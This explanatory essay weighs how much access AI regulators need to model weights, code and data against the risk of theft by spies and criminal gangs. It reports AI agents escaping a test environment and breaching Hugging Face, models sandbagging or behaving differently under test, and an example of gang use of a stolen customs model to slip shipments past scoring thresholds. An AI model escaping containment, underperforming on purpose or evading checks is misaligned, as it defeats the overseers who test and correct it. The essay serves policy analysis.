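# Regulators' Access to AI Systems and the Risk of Espionage and Organised Crime

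## What regulators ask to see and who else wants it

An AI regulator is a public body with legal power to inspect AI systems and order changes to them. Its inspectors may need material that AI developers and users normally keep private, such as source code, training data and internal test results. Some of the systems are commercial, like the large language models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell. Others belong to the state and help police, border, tax and defence bodies decide whom or what to examine. The material that lets an inspector find a fault in such a system could also help a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group copy, evade or break it. Attackers can try to hack or infiltrate any office that holds a copy of the material, or bribe its staff. People who accept both the need for access and the risk still disagree about how much access regulators should have.

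### A model that picks cargo to search

Dutch Customs processes over 700 million declarations a year, too many to assess by hand, so it uses algorithms to help decide which consignments its officers check, according to the *Customs* page of the Dutch Algorithm Register, a government website that describes the algorithms public bodies use. Some of these algorithms are hand-written rules. Customs services elsewhere also use machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from past cases. iAfrica reports that Tunisia's new tool uses the type of goods, country of origin, declared value, import history and traders' profiles. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhancing drug detection in international mail with predictive AI* describes HERMES, a model used in Australia to pick out international mail that may contain drugs.

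*GraphFC* (2023), a paper on customs fraud, describes the usual set-up, in which a model predicts whether the transaction in each declaration is illicit and how much money is at stake. Customs ranks the declarations by those predictions and inspects from the top down. The model learns from past declarations with known outcomes, which are few because officers inspect only a small share of shipments.

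Suppose a port uses a model of this kind to detect drug smuggling. The model scores each container from 0 to 1, and officers search every container that scores above 0.8. In one month, 100,000 containers arrive, and officers search the 1,000 that the model picks and find drugs in 50. An inspector can't judge whether the model works from this 5% hit rate, because it leaves out any drugs in the other 99,000 containers. If officers also search 1,000 of those at random and find drugs in five, the inspector can estimate that about 495 of the 99,000 contained drugs. The model then caught 50 of about 545 drug shipments, or 9%.

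Investigators of fraudulent claims have the same difficulty. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) points out that they see fraud only in the claims they investigate, so a model trained on the claims it selected can keep missing fraud in the kinds of claims it never selects. The paper proposes making selection partly random, so that investigators often, but not always, take high-scoring claims and occasionally take low-scoring ones.

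The same gap can bias the model. Suppose officers have for years searched cargo from one country ten times as often as cargo from another, and the model's builders labelled every unsearched container as clean. The first country will then look about ten times as risky, even if smuggling is equally common in both. To catch that mistake, an inspector needs the training data and the code that prepared it. The inspector also needs the scores of all containers, the results of all searches and the 0.8 threshold. Ideally, the inspector would also have a working copy of the model, to change the country of origin on a declaration, hold everything else fixed and see how far the score moves.

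A smuggling group with that working copy could run the same experiment. It would enter a planned shipment and vary the declared weight, the consignor and the route until the score dropped below 0.8. Without the copy, each trial would require a real shipment and might lead to arrests. The search results would also help, since they show which hiding places officers know about. A list of low-risk traders might be more useful than either. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Detect risks in customs declarations for compliance with authorisation requirement* describes an algorithm, covering goods with military uses, under which officers check "known and reliable" companies less. A gang with such a list would know which firms to buy or corrupt. The group could not learn from any file which shipments will be searched at random, provided customs makes a new random selection each time.

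A foreign intelligence service might want goods that sanctions deny its country, rather than cocaine. According to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Eerste Stand-van-zakenbrief Douane 2026* (2026), Dutch Customs enforces the EU's sanctions on Russia and Belarus, which since April 2026 have included a ban on exporting certain computer-controlled machine tools and radio equipment to Kyrgyzstan, to stop buyers from getting round the main measures. A purchasing agent who knew which declarations trigger a check could write ones that don't. The service could also search the trading records in the training data to learn who supplies a rival's arms makers, or leak a few true and embarrassing files about how the model treats cargo from certain countries. Or it could try to change the live model so that one consignor always scores low, or so that every container scores high and the port comes to a halt.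 Changing the live model would take more than a stolen copy, but the copy would show where a small change does the most damage.

### What a regulator can ask for

Regulators ask for the same kinds of material whether a system sorts containers or is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems.

| Material | Use to an inspector | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Shows what the system is for and which data it takes in | A map of where to look, seldom enough alone |
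| Internal test results | Show which weaknesses the maker knew of and whether it fixed them | A ready list of weaknesses, good until someone fixes them |
| Incident reports | Show how the system fails in use | Show which attacks worked and which ones the defenders noticed |
| Training data | Exposes gaps, errors and biased labels | Personal and commercial records, and a guide to blind spots |
| Source code | Shows how the system prepares data and turns a score into a decision | Software flaws, thresholds and exceptions |
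| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Allow unlimited testing and study of the model's inner workings | A working copy, for anyone with enough computing power |
| Live access | Lets the inspector test the system as it really runs | A way to probe it and, with the right permissions, to tamper with it |

Regulators' powers over this material vary. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models (those that can do a wide range of tasks), can request access to a model and its source code. Government testers, which are public institutes that examine models but cannot order changes, want much of the same material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes private auditors for AI companies, who would also want much of it. They would interview staff and see model internals, training processes, and records of how the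 company allocates its computing power and governs itself.

A stolen cargo model would be valuable mainly for evading customs, because it is tuned to one country's trade and would work poorly for another country's customs service. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights, by contrast, has the product itself.

### Kinds of access

Two of the standard terms for access, "black-box" and "white-box", come from computer security. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses them in its *Information security and integrity* guidance to describe how much access an attacker has. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model and observe how outputs relate to inputs. In a white-box attack, the attacker has complete access to the model.

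The same terms describe an inspector's access. An inspector with black-box access to the cargo model submits declarations and gets back "search" or "pass". With grey-box access, the inspector can also see some of the model's internals, such as the exact score and how much each field contributed to it. With white-box access, the inspector can see all the internals, including the weights, and so can trace how the model reached a score and search systematically for the smallest change to a declaration that flips the decision. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: source code, training data, internal test results and staff.

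Deeper access to a system is not necessarily more useful or more dangerous. In the cargo example, an inspector could have broad outside-the-box access without touching the model, and might learn more that way, because the weights would not show the results of random searches or the labelling mistake. A thief might also prefer the list of trusted traders, which is in a separate database, to the model itself.

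In its guidance, the ICO asks organisations to assess the trade-off between a model's explainability and its security, because a more explainable model is more vulnerable to two privacy attacks. In model inversion, an attacker who already knows something about a person in the training data infers more about them. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a given person was in the data. The ICO also treats access by outsiders, at least those other than regulators, as a security risk, and expects organisations to monitor third parties' access to models and training data closely and restrict it as necessary.

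### Disclosure to a regulator and publication

Regulator access means confidential disclosure to a regulator, while publication means disclosure to everyone, including attackers. For example, the Dutch Algorithm Register publishes the purpose, the data fields and a sample rule for an algorithm that looks for goods with military uses. Under that rule, if a shipment has an abnormal weight, an officer checks the declaration by hand and may select the shipment for a fuller inspection. Smugglers can learn from the entry that weight matters, which most will have guessed, but it gives no figure for an abnormal weight. A regulator would need that figure to judge whether the rule is sensible.

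People often confuse arguments about making information public with arguments about showing it to inspectors in confidence. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, argued that US customs should publish its targeting methods, which were "now mostly secret" even though customs used personal data to make decisions about individuals (EPIC, 2019). Smugglers would also read published methods, which is a fair objection to EPIC's proposal. The objection does not apply to letting a few vetted inspectors read the methods in a locked room, because the risk then depends on how trustworthy the inspectors are and how secure the room is.

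Even if public registers never help a smuggler, that would be weak evidence that customs can safely hand over thresholds, search results and weights, which the registers leave out. Publication also cannot replace confidential access. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details of frontier systems are rightly confidential and need experts to interpret them. Under their scheme, the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full text of an audit report, while the public could get a summary or redacted version.

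### Who wants the material and how they get it

Intelligence services may want to copy a system, evade it, sabotage it or discredit it. They can hack, and they can spend years cultivating an insider, a person with legitimate access who misuses it by choice, for money or under pressure. ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* reports a warning from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, that sensitive datasets and the chance to reverse-engineer advances draw hostile states to AI research. The institute also warned that these states could take tools researchers built to counter AI misuse and use them to learn how to avoid detection. The warning was about universities, but its point about defensive tools applies at least as well to a regulator, whose files would contain other people's test results and descriptions of their safeguards.

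Organised crime mostly wants to evade detection, to extort or to resell. Information can reduce the number of people smugglers need to bribe. OCCRP's *Inside Job*, an investigation by a network of reporters who cover organised crime, describes a hacker who broke into the IT systems of major European ports and sold what he found to cocaine traffickers. Traffickers once had to corrupt a long chain of port staff, from crane operators to customs inspectors, but experts told the reporters that with a hacker's help they need little more than one corrupt employee and a truck driver. Customs offices are targets too. The Dutch Ministry of Finance told parliament that police arrested three Dutch customs employees in April 2026 on suspicion of computer intrusion and breach of official secrecy.

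A gang can make money from an inspector's files without understanding AI. Ransomware groups used to encrypt a victim's data and charge for the key. They now rely more on threats to publish what they have stolen, according to *The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime* (2026), by Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. One of them, DragonForce, offers its partners an analysis of the stolen data, call scripts and draft letters for pressuring the victim. If a gang stole a company's source code from a regulator, it could demand money from both the regulator and the company.

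States also work with criminals in hybrid warfare, which is hostile action short of open war that mixes espionage, cyberattack, sabotage, disinformation and the use of criminals. Europol's *EU SOCTA 2025* (2025), its assessment of serious and organised crime, explains why the partnership suits both sides. The state can deny involvement because the attack looks like ordinary crime, and it saves money by using networks that already have the infrastructure and often a global reach. The criminals get paid, and some get a safe haven from prosecution or access to advanced tools. Europol compares the method to a woodpecker, whose many small strikes weaken a tree over time. Investigators may at first take each attack for an isolated incident.

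Europol has become more definite about criminals stealing data for states. In 2025 it wrote that criminal networks "can" do this. A year later it stated that hybrid threat actors use cybercriminals as proxies for intrusions, data theft and ransomware attacks. Some of the criminals do not know whom they are working for, and others act under coercion or in exchange for protection. Neither passage gives a count of cases, so they show that this happens but not how often. For anyone guarding AI material, this means that a gang that could never run a frontier model might still steal its weights for someone else. A regulator that prepared only for criminals interested in its own field would miss such gangs.

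### The trade-off

Too little access leaves faults unfound, and too much may lose the material to someone who will use it. The choice can be written as a rough inequality. For any one item, let *d* be the amount by which handing it over raises the chance that inspectors find and correct a serious fault, and *F* the harm that the fault would otherwise do. Let *p* be the amount by which handing it over raises the chance that an attacker gets it, and *L* the harm that follows if one does. Handing it over is worthwhile when

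*d* × *F* > *p* × *L*.

Nobody can estimate these numbers very precisely, but the formula is still useful because *d* and *p* measure only the increases due to the regulator's access. If the maker would have found and fixed the fault anyway, *d* is close to zero. If an attacker could and would take the file just as easily from the maker, *p* is close to zero, however poor the regulator's security. The result also differs for each item. For the cargo model's search results, *d* is large. For the weights of a frontier model, *L* may be enormous, and people disagree about how large *d* is.

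The steepness of the trade-off depends on four things. The first is how much the material is worth to an attacker, which sets *L*. The second is how well the regulator guards it, and the third is whether the law can limit exposure, for example by restricting who may hold a copy and for how long. Both affect *p*. The fourth is whether the regulator needs to receive the material at all. If inspectors could run every test they need on the maker's own machines and take away only the results, *p* would fall a long way and *d* might hardly change.

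## The case for giving regulators deep access

In March 2026 the European Commission published draft rules on how it would inspect general-purpose AI models. Inspectors could ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access the company gives its employees. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supports those powers. In the institute's submission, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) argues that testing a model only through its ordinary interface would miss some of the risks the AI Act is meant to catch.

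Other supporters of deep access would give it to different people. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, whom public bodies would accredit and supervise. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write about outside evaluators who test whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack. Applied to a regulator, their shared argument has four premises:

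1. Some serious faults do not show in a system's outputs.
2. Nobody can rely on the company's own report to reveal them.
3. A regulator with deep access would find them.
4. The harm this prevents is greater than the added risk of theft or leaks.

### Faults that outputs do not show

In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls that claim unsubstantiated. Its main objection is that a model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 100,000. An inspector who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answers, and would need to try about 300,000 for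 a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

White-box access makes the search for inputs that cause a model to fail much less random. A model's gradients show how each small change to an input would change the output, so a program can follow them towards an input that causes a failure. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, by using this method on open models, whose weights anyone can download. The attacks then worked on the closed models too. This shows that the method is powerful, but also that inspectors can get some of its benefit without the weights of the model they are inspecting.

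Inspectors who can fine-tune a model, meaning train it a little further, can also look for abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid most of a model's safety training.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that black-box testing is the minimum any audit needs, because it shows how a system would behave in practice and carries fewer risks than deeper access. That argument is weakest when the system can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

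Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software recognised the official emissions test, using clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only while the test lasted. In a 2014 report, researchers at West Virginia University described tests of two of these cars, a Jetta and a Passat. On rollers in a California laboratory, both met the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which are harmful exhaust gases. On the road, measured with portable equipment, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulator tested again and still found high emissions. The company admitted using the software in September 2015, after US regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 diesel models.

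Contag and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, read Volkswagen's engine software and found that it compared the distance the car had covered over time with the profiles of standard emissions tests. The documentation presented the routine as related to engine noise. The researchers then wrote a program to look for the same logic in about 900 versions of the engine software and found a possible cheat in more than 400, spanning eight years. They also found a different cheat in software from Fiat Chrysler.

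The Volkswagen case only partly supports giving regulators deep access. The cars' outputs, in this case their emissions, did reveal the fault once somebody measured them outside the test conditions the software was written to detect. Reading the code showed how the cheat worked, how widely the company had used it and that it was deliberate. But an inspector who had asked for the code at the start might well have missed a few lines labelled as relating to engine noise. The case also offers little evidence about the risk of theft, because the software was already in every car sold, whereas customers of a closed AI model do not have its weights.

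Language models may also behave differently when they detect a test, even if nobody programmed them to. Uuk cites a 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", which is deliberate underperformance by the model. Uuk concludes that METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning. Watching the model in real use would be the equivalent of a road test for a car, but an inspector would need the company's logs to do it, and those are a form of outside-the-box access.

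### What companies report about themselves

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to depend on a company's own tests. The company may not fully understand what it has built, and it is deciding whether a product is safe while competing to release it.

Even an honest company cannot report a fault it has not noticed. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported, based on the company's own account, that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later.

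An accurate report can also leave out something important. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the figure more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

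METR had access to much more than the private report. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study in which a small team examined staff surveys and data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

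METR showed that Anthropic's public statement sounded more certain than the evidence justified, on a point that mattered for a safety threshold. The range was too wide to show that the statement was false. METR based this finding on documents, data and interviews. It had only restricted access to the unreleased models and did not need their weights.

Other reviews reached different conclusions. METR read the unredacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly (METR, 2026). In its review of a February report on automated research, METR decided that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because of the size and wording of a staff survey (METR, 2026). So companies' reports can be fair, but the public often can't tell which ones are. Anthropic agreed to all these reviews, but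 a company with more to hide would be less likely to agree. A regulator could compel such a company to disclose information, while METR could not.

METR also could not show the public everything it relied on. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

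### What each level of access can establish

Charnock and colleagues split access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They combine these into three levels to help interpret the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term precisely.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can establish | When it might suit |
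|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, including to versions without safety training; the model's written reasoning; the ability to switch off filters; basic information on training data and safeguards; at least 20 working days | Obvious weaknesses and a rough idea of what the model can do | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks words, the probabilities it gives them, the filters' responses and a detailed account of the company's test methods | Hidden abilities, more precise estimates of performance and gaps in the safeguards | Large jumps in capability |
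| AL3 | All of AL2, plus activations, gradients, direct access to the filters and their thresholds, a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports; more than 20 working days | Concealed behaviour, possible sandbagging and whether the company's reported results hold up | Step changes in capability, or when release depends on the result |

AL2 improves on AL1 partly because it can make rare dangerous answers easier to measure. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving a dangerous answer to a prompt. An evaluator with black-box access must ask many times to estimate that figure. An evaluator who can see the probability the model assigns to each word can sometimes estimate it from far fewer attempts. AL3 adds tools for looking inside the model. One example is a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations for signs that it is lying.

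Time limits what evaluators can do at any level of access. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's 2025 model, had about a week. In that time they could run standard tests but would struggle to design new ones or repeat failed ones. Detailed documents would also be of little use without time to read them.

There is less evidence for AL3 than for the lower levels. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on a closed model, so the evidence of its benefits came from open models.

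Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which cover the company as well as its models. At the first level, auditors spend weeks on one system and accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At the second, they spend months, see part of the model's internals, rerun some of the company's tests and interview staff, which can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results. The third level adds white-box access and years of monitoring, and could catch most concealment. Only the fourth, which includes checks on the computing hardware itself, is meant to catch a company determined to deceive its auditors.

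A company-wide view matters because an inspector can study one model in depth and miss the dangerous one. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may have many versions of a model, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) applies the point to the Hugging Face breach, where the problem arose long before release, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo, which evaluates AI models and has taken steps to become an embedded evaluator itself, wants outsiders to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

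### How much depth adds

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the value of deeper access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how far into a model it could see. Depth of access mattered a lot for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

One auditing task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. Across 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort cases into categories), seeing the internals reduced the auditor's error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap between the groups is 1. Using a larger auditor reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. The small benefit from seeing the internals is expected, because the gap is a difference between average outputs, which enough queries will reveal.

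Another task was to catch a developer who cheats by reporting the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor chose. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and scored auditors by the probability that they would rank a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, however many queries they made. On average, seeing the model's raw score added 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06 and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Together these bring auditors' scores to about 0.69, which is useful but far from conclusive.

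The last task was to detect lies by four large language models. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals scored 0.90. With 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and one layer it scored 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. A company could therefore give an inspector nearly all the benefit by sharing a small part of the internals, without handing over the weights.

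These scores are for the kind of lie that the auditors trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new kinds, and for one kind deeper access made the auditor slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the auditor had learned details specific to its training examples. Inspectors looking for a fault that nobody has seen before would have the same problem, although better methods might achieve more with the same access.

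Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, and the team that could only query the model did not. The successful team had both, so the result alone does not show that it needed the weights.

### Whether regulators could use it

Critics often object that regulators seldom use deep access well because they lack skilled staff. Supporters of deep access concede much of this. Brundage and colleagues write that most governments struggle to recruit and retain enough experts and to keep up with AI development. Uuk describes the pool of qualified evaluators as very limited.

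Regulators who get more material still need the skill to judge it. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) compared audit reports written with and without evidence from inside a model, across 60 cases. The reports cited an average of 3.87 items with only surface evidence and 10.13 with internal evidence. But when the researchers shuffled which internal evidence was relevant, the reports still cited 9.65 items. A report with many citations could therefore give a regulator false confidence.

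Uuk proposes recruiting from industry. Until August 2028, the Commission could appoint experts straight from AI companies if they cut their current ties. After that, stricter rules on past ties would apply. In both periods, experts would have to wait 12 months after their appointment before joining an AI company, so that they could not trade a favourable assessment for a job. Uuk also proposes training, funding for independent evaluators and a public register of people who have worked with the AI Office.

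Brundage and colleagues would instead leave most of the work to private auditors, as in financial auditing, and have governments set standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones. They acknowledge financial auditing's failures, such as at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and warn against auditors who depend on a few large clients for their income. They therefore want limits on conflicts of interest and, at higher levels of assurance, want auditors to be paid by someone other than the company they audit.

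California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets companies design their own safety practices but empowers public bodies to verify the companies' claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

Both replies to the staffing objection are plausible, but they lead to different conclusions about access. If the Commission hires enough experts, its own staff could make good use of a model's internals. If private auditors do the technical work, the regulator mainly needs their findings and the power to check a sample, and may never need to hold the most sensitive material.

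### The harm prevented and the risk added

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the risks of deeper access. Even the word probabilities at AL2 can reveal a model's size and architecture. Activations and gradients, at AL3, could help someone reconstruct parts of the model, and possibly its weights. A dishonest evaluator could use a version without safety training to plan a cyberattack. Even if evaluators are honest, a thief could use their notes to get round the filters. Evaluators who work with several companies might also unintentionally pass knowledge between them.

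They propose technical, legal and physical safeguards. The technical ones include interfaces that let evaluators run tests while the weights stay on the company's servers, accounts that expire, access limited to what each person needs, and records of who opened which file. Uuk, however, welcomes a power to make companies switch off logging that could track the Commission's tests. The legal safeguards are mainly confidentiality agreements and rules of engagement. The physical ones include vetting, escorts and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not remove them.

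Charnock and colleagues think that, with such measures, AL2 is "clearly within reach" and unlikely to pose significant security risks. They also reason that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often commission outside assessments voluntarily. This is weak evidence about giving regulators the power to demand all three levels, because a company that volunteers can choose the evaluator, the terms and the material.

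Casper and colleagues make the stronger claim that safeguards could reduce the risk from auditors to about the level that a company's own employees pose. Suppose 400 employees can reach a model's weights and eight inspectors join them under the same controls. If everyone is equally likely to leak, the inspectors raise the risk by 2%. That would make *p*, the added chance of theft, very small, and even a modest chance of finding a serious fault could justify giving the inspectors access.

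Casper and colleagues support the comparison with practices in financial auditing and nuclear inspection, not with data on leaks. The comparison also assumes that an inspector is no more attractive to a spy than an employee is, which may be wrong if the inspector sees several companies' secrets. And it holds only while inspectors work inside the company's defences, because a regulator that takes a copy back to its office gives thieves a second place to attack.

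For now, most of these proposals do not depend on regulators holding weights. Brundage and colleagues recommend their lowest level of assurance for frontier AI in general, at a very rough cost of $300,000 to $600,000 per audit. They recommend the next level, at very roughly $1 million or more per audit, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think the level with white-box access is not yet feasible. Uuk wants the Commission to have access to weights now, but inspectors could study them on the company's machines without taking a copy.

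## The case for limiting what regulators can see and keep

In April 2026, two industry groups asked the European Commission to narrow the inspection powers in its draft rules. BSA (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, wants the Commission to remove every reference to outsiders' access to model weights. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, calls the proposed access "unlimited and thereby clearly disproportionate". Neither group disputes that the Commission may evaluate models, but both object to how much inspectors could see and who would hold the material.

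Supporters of limits argue that model weights are worth stealing, so each new copy, and each person or connection that can reach one, gives a thief another chance. They conclude that inspectors should receive only what they need to answer a stated question. Documents and tests of a model's outputs will often be enough. Where they aren't, inspectors should examine further material without taking it out of the developer's custody.

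### What the industry groups propose

CCIA Europe wants the Commission to try the least intrusive option first. Inspectors would start with documents, then query the model through an application programming interface (API), the channel that customers' software uses, and request deeper access only as a last resort. CCIA Europe points out that the AI Act already limits the AI Office to strictly necessary data. BSA would add a discussion with the developer before any formal request, because the developer's tests and records may already contain the answer.

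This order suits some questions better than others. The company's test results and a few thousand queries may be enough to show whether a chatbot readily explains how to make a weapon. But inspectors who suspect that a model underperforms on purpose during tests may learn little from more queries and company documents. They would then need to reach the last resort quickly, ideally before the company releases the model.

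Policymakers increasingly expect developers to control and monitor access to a model's weights throughout its life, and BSA argues that forcing developers to hand the weights over contradicts that expectation. It also fears setting a precedent, since governments with weaker security or hostile aims could make the same demand. If ten governments each held a copy, and each had an independent 2% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one copy would get out would be about 18% a year. The precedent matters less for hostile governments, which can make the demand without the EU's example.

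BSA also claims that the AI Office could fully achieve its aims through monitored API access, joint testing or secure environments in which the developer keeps custody of the model. That depends on what inspectors may do in those environments. BSA lists fine-tuning among the dangers of handing over weights, but evaluators need to fine-tune a model to look for hidden abilities. A secure environment that allowed fine-tuning and showed the model's internals could replace a copy of the weights for most purposes, but an API that returned only text could not.

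CCIA Europe also wants the Commission to verify outside experts' security before appointing them, and wants the experts to delete the information they hold when their contracts end. It worries that an expert who evaluates several competing companies could leak one company's secrets to another. Supporters of deep access could accept most of these controls, though limiting each expert to one company would shrink an already small pool of experts.

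### RAND's five security levels

On the risk of theft, BSA cites *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Attackers have already used most of these methods against real targets. Two of the methods are directly relevant to regulators, because a thief can target an extra, less secure copy of the weights or exploit access that the targeted organisation approved. RAND warns that one badly guarded copy can defeat an otherwise comprehensive defence.

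RAND then defined five security levels. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and should stop a stronger class of attacker. A follow-up RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same classes and gives the staff and budget of a typical attack in each.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of one attack | Examples of what it adds |
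|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with few resources but real access | Software that lets staff use weights without easily copying them, sign-off by several people, a programme to detect insiders, two independent layers of security |
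| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, no personal devices near the machines, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

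The hardware limit at level 4 works because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes while its answers are short. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets only 100 megabytes leave each day. An intruder who controlled all the software would still need 20,000 days, or about 55 years, to get the whole file out. If the company sends a regulator a copy on disks, the limit does not protect that copy.

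The levels rest on expert judgement rather than measured rates of theft, and the experts agreed less about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts also disagreed about whether limits on output work and whether a company could impose them without harming legitimate use.

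### What a regulator would have to build

A regulator that wanted to hold weights at level 3 would need dedicated machines in a guarded building, and software that let inspectors run tests but made the weights hard to copy. Several people would have to approve sensitive access. The regulator would also need a programme for detecting insider threats, security staff who had dealt with state-backed hackers, and a well-funded outside team to attack its defences regularly. It would also need enough specialised chips to run the model.

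Level 4 might mean rebuilding the data centre because, at this level, RAND does not trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The security team would need experience with intelligence agencies and the authority to refuse requests from other parts of the organisation. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the specialised buildings, accreditation and government coordination could take years.

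Others are trying to make level 5 possible. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes an American national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. The Institute for Security and Technology's page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, data-centre operators and chip providers, who are writing a technical roadmap and a standard. Either project might give regulators a design to copy, but each regulator would still have to pay for its own building and staff.

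A regulator could keep a model's weights secure more easily than a developer in some ways. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people authorised to access its weights to the low tens, but an inspection team could be that small from the start. The regulator also wouldn't serve millions of customers, so it could keep the model off the internet and limit output much more strictly. But it would still have to build a secure store for a few inspections a year, which is a strong practical argument for using the developer's.

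### Where developers stand in 2026

The leading developers don't meet the upper levels either. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the Financial Times reported on 4 December, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. But Faisal adds that Anthropic's own August risk report described some attackers as outside the scope of its safeguards, including sophisticated insiders and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws. The exact rating is uncertain, but Anthropic doesn't claim to be safe from the attackers that levels 4 and 5 address.

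It might seem that a regulator's copy adds little risk if a foreign state could rob the company anyway. Let *c* be the chance that an attacker steals the weights from the company and *r* the chance that it steals them from the regulator. If the two are independent, the added risk is

*p* = (1 − *c*) × *r*.

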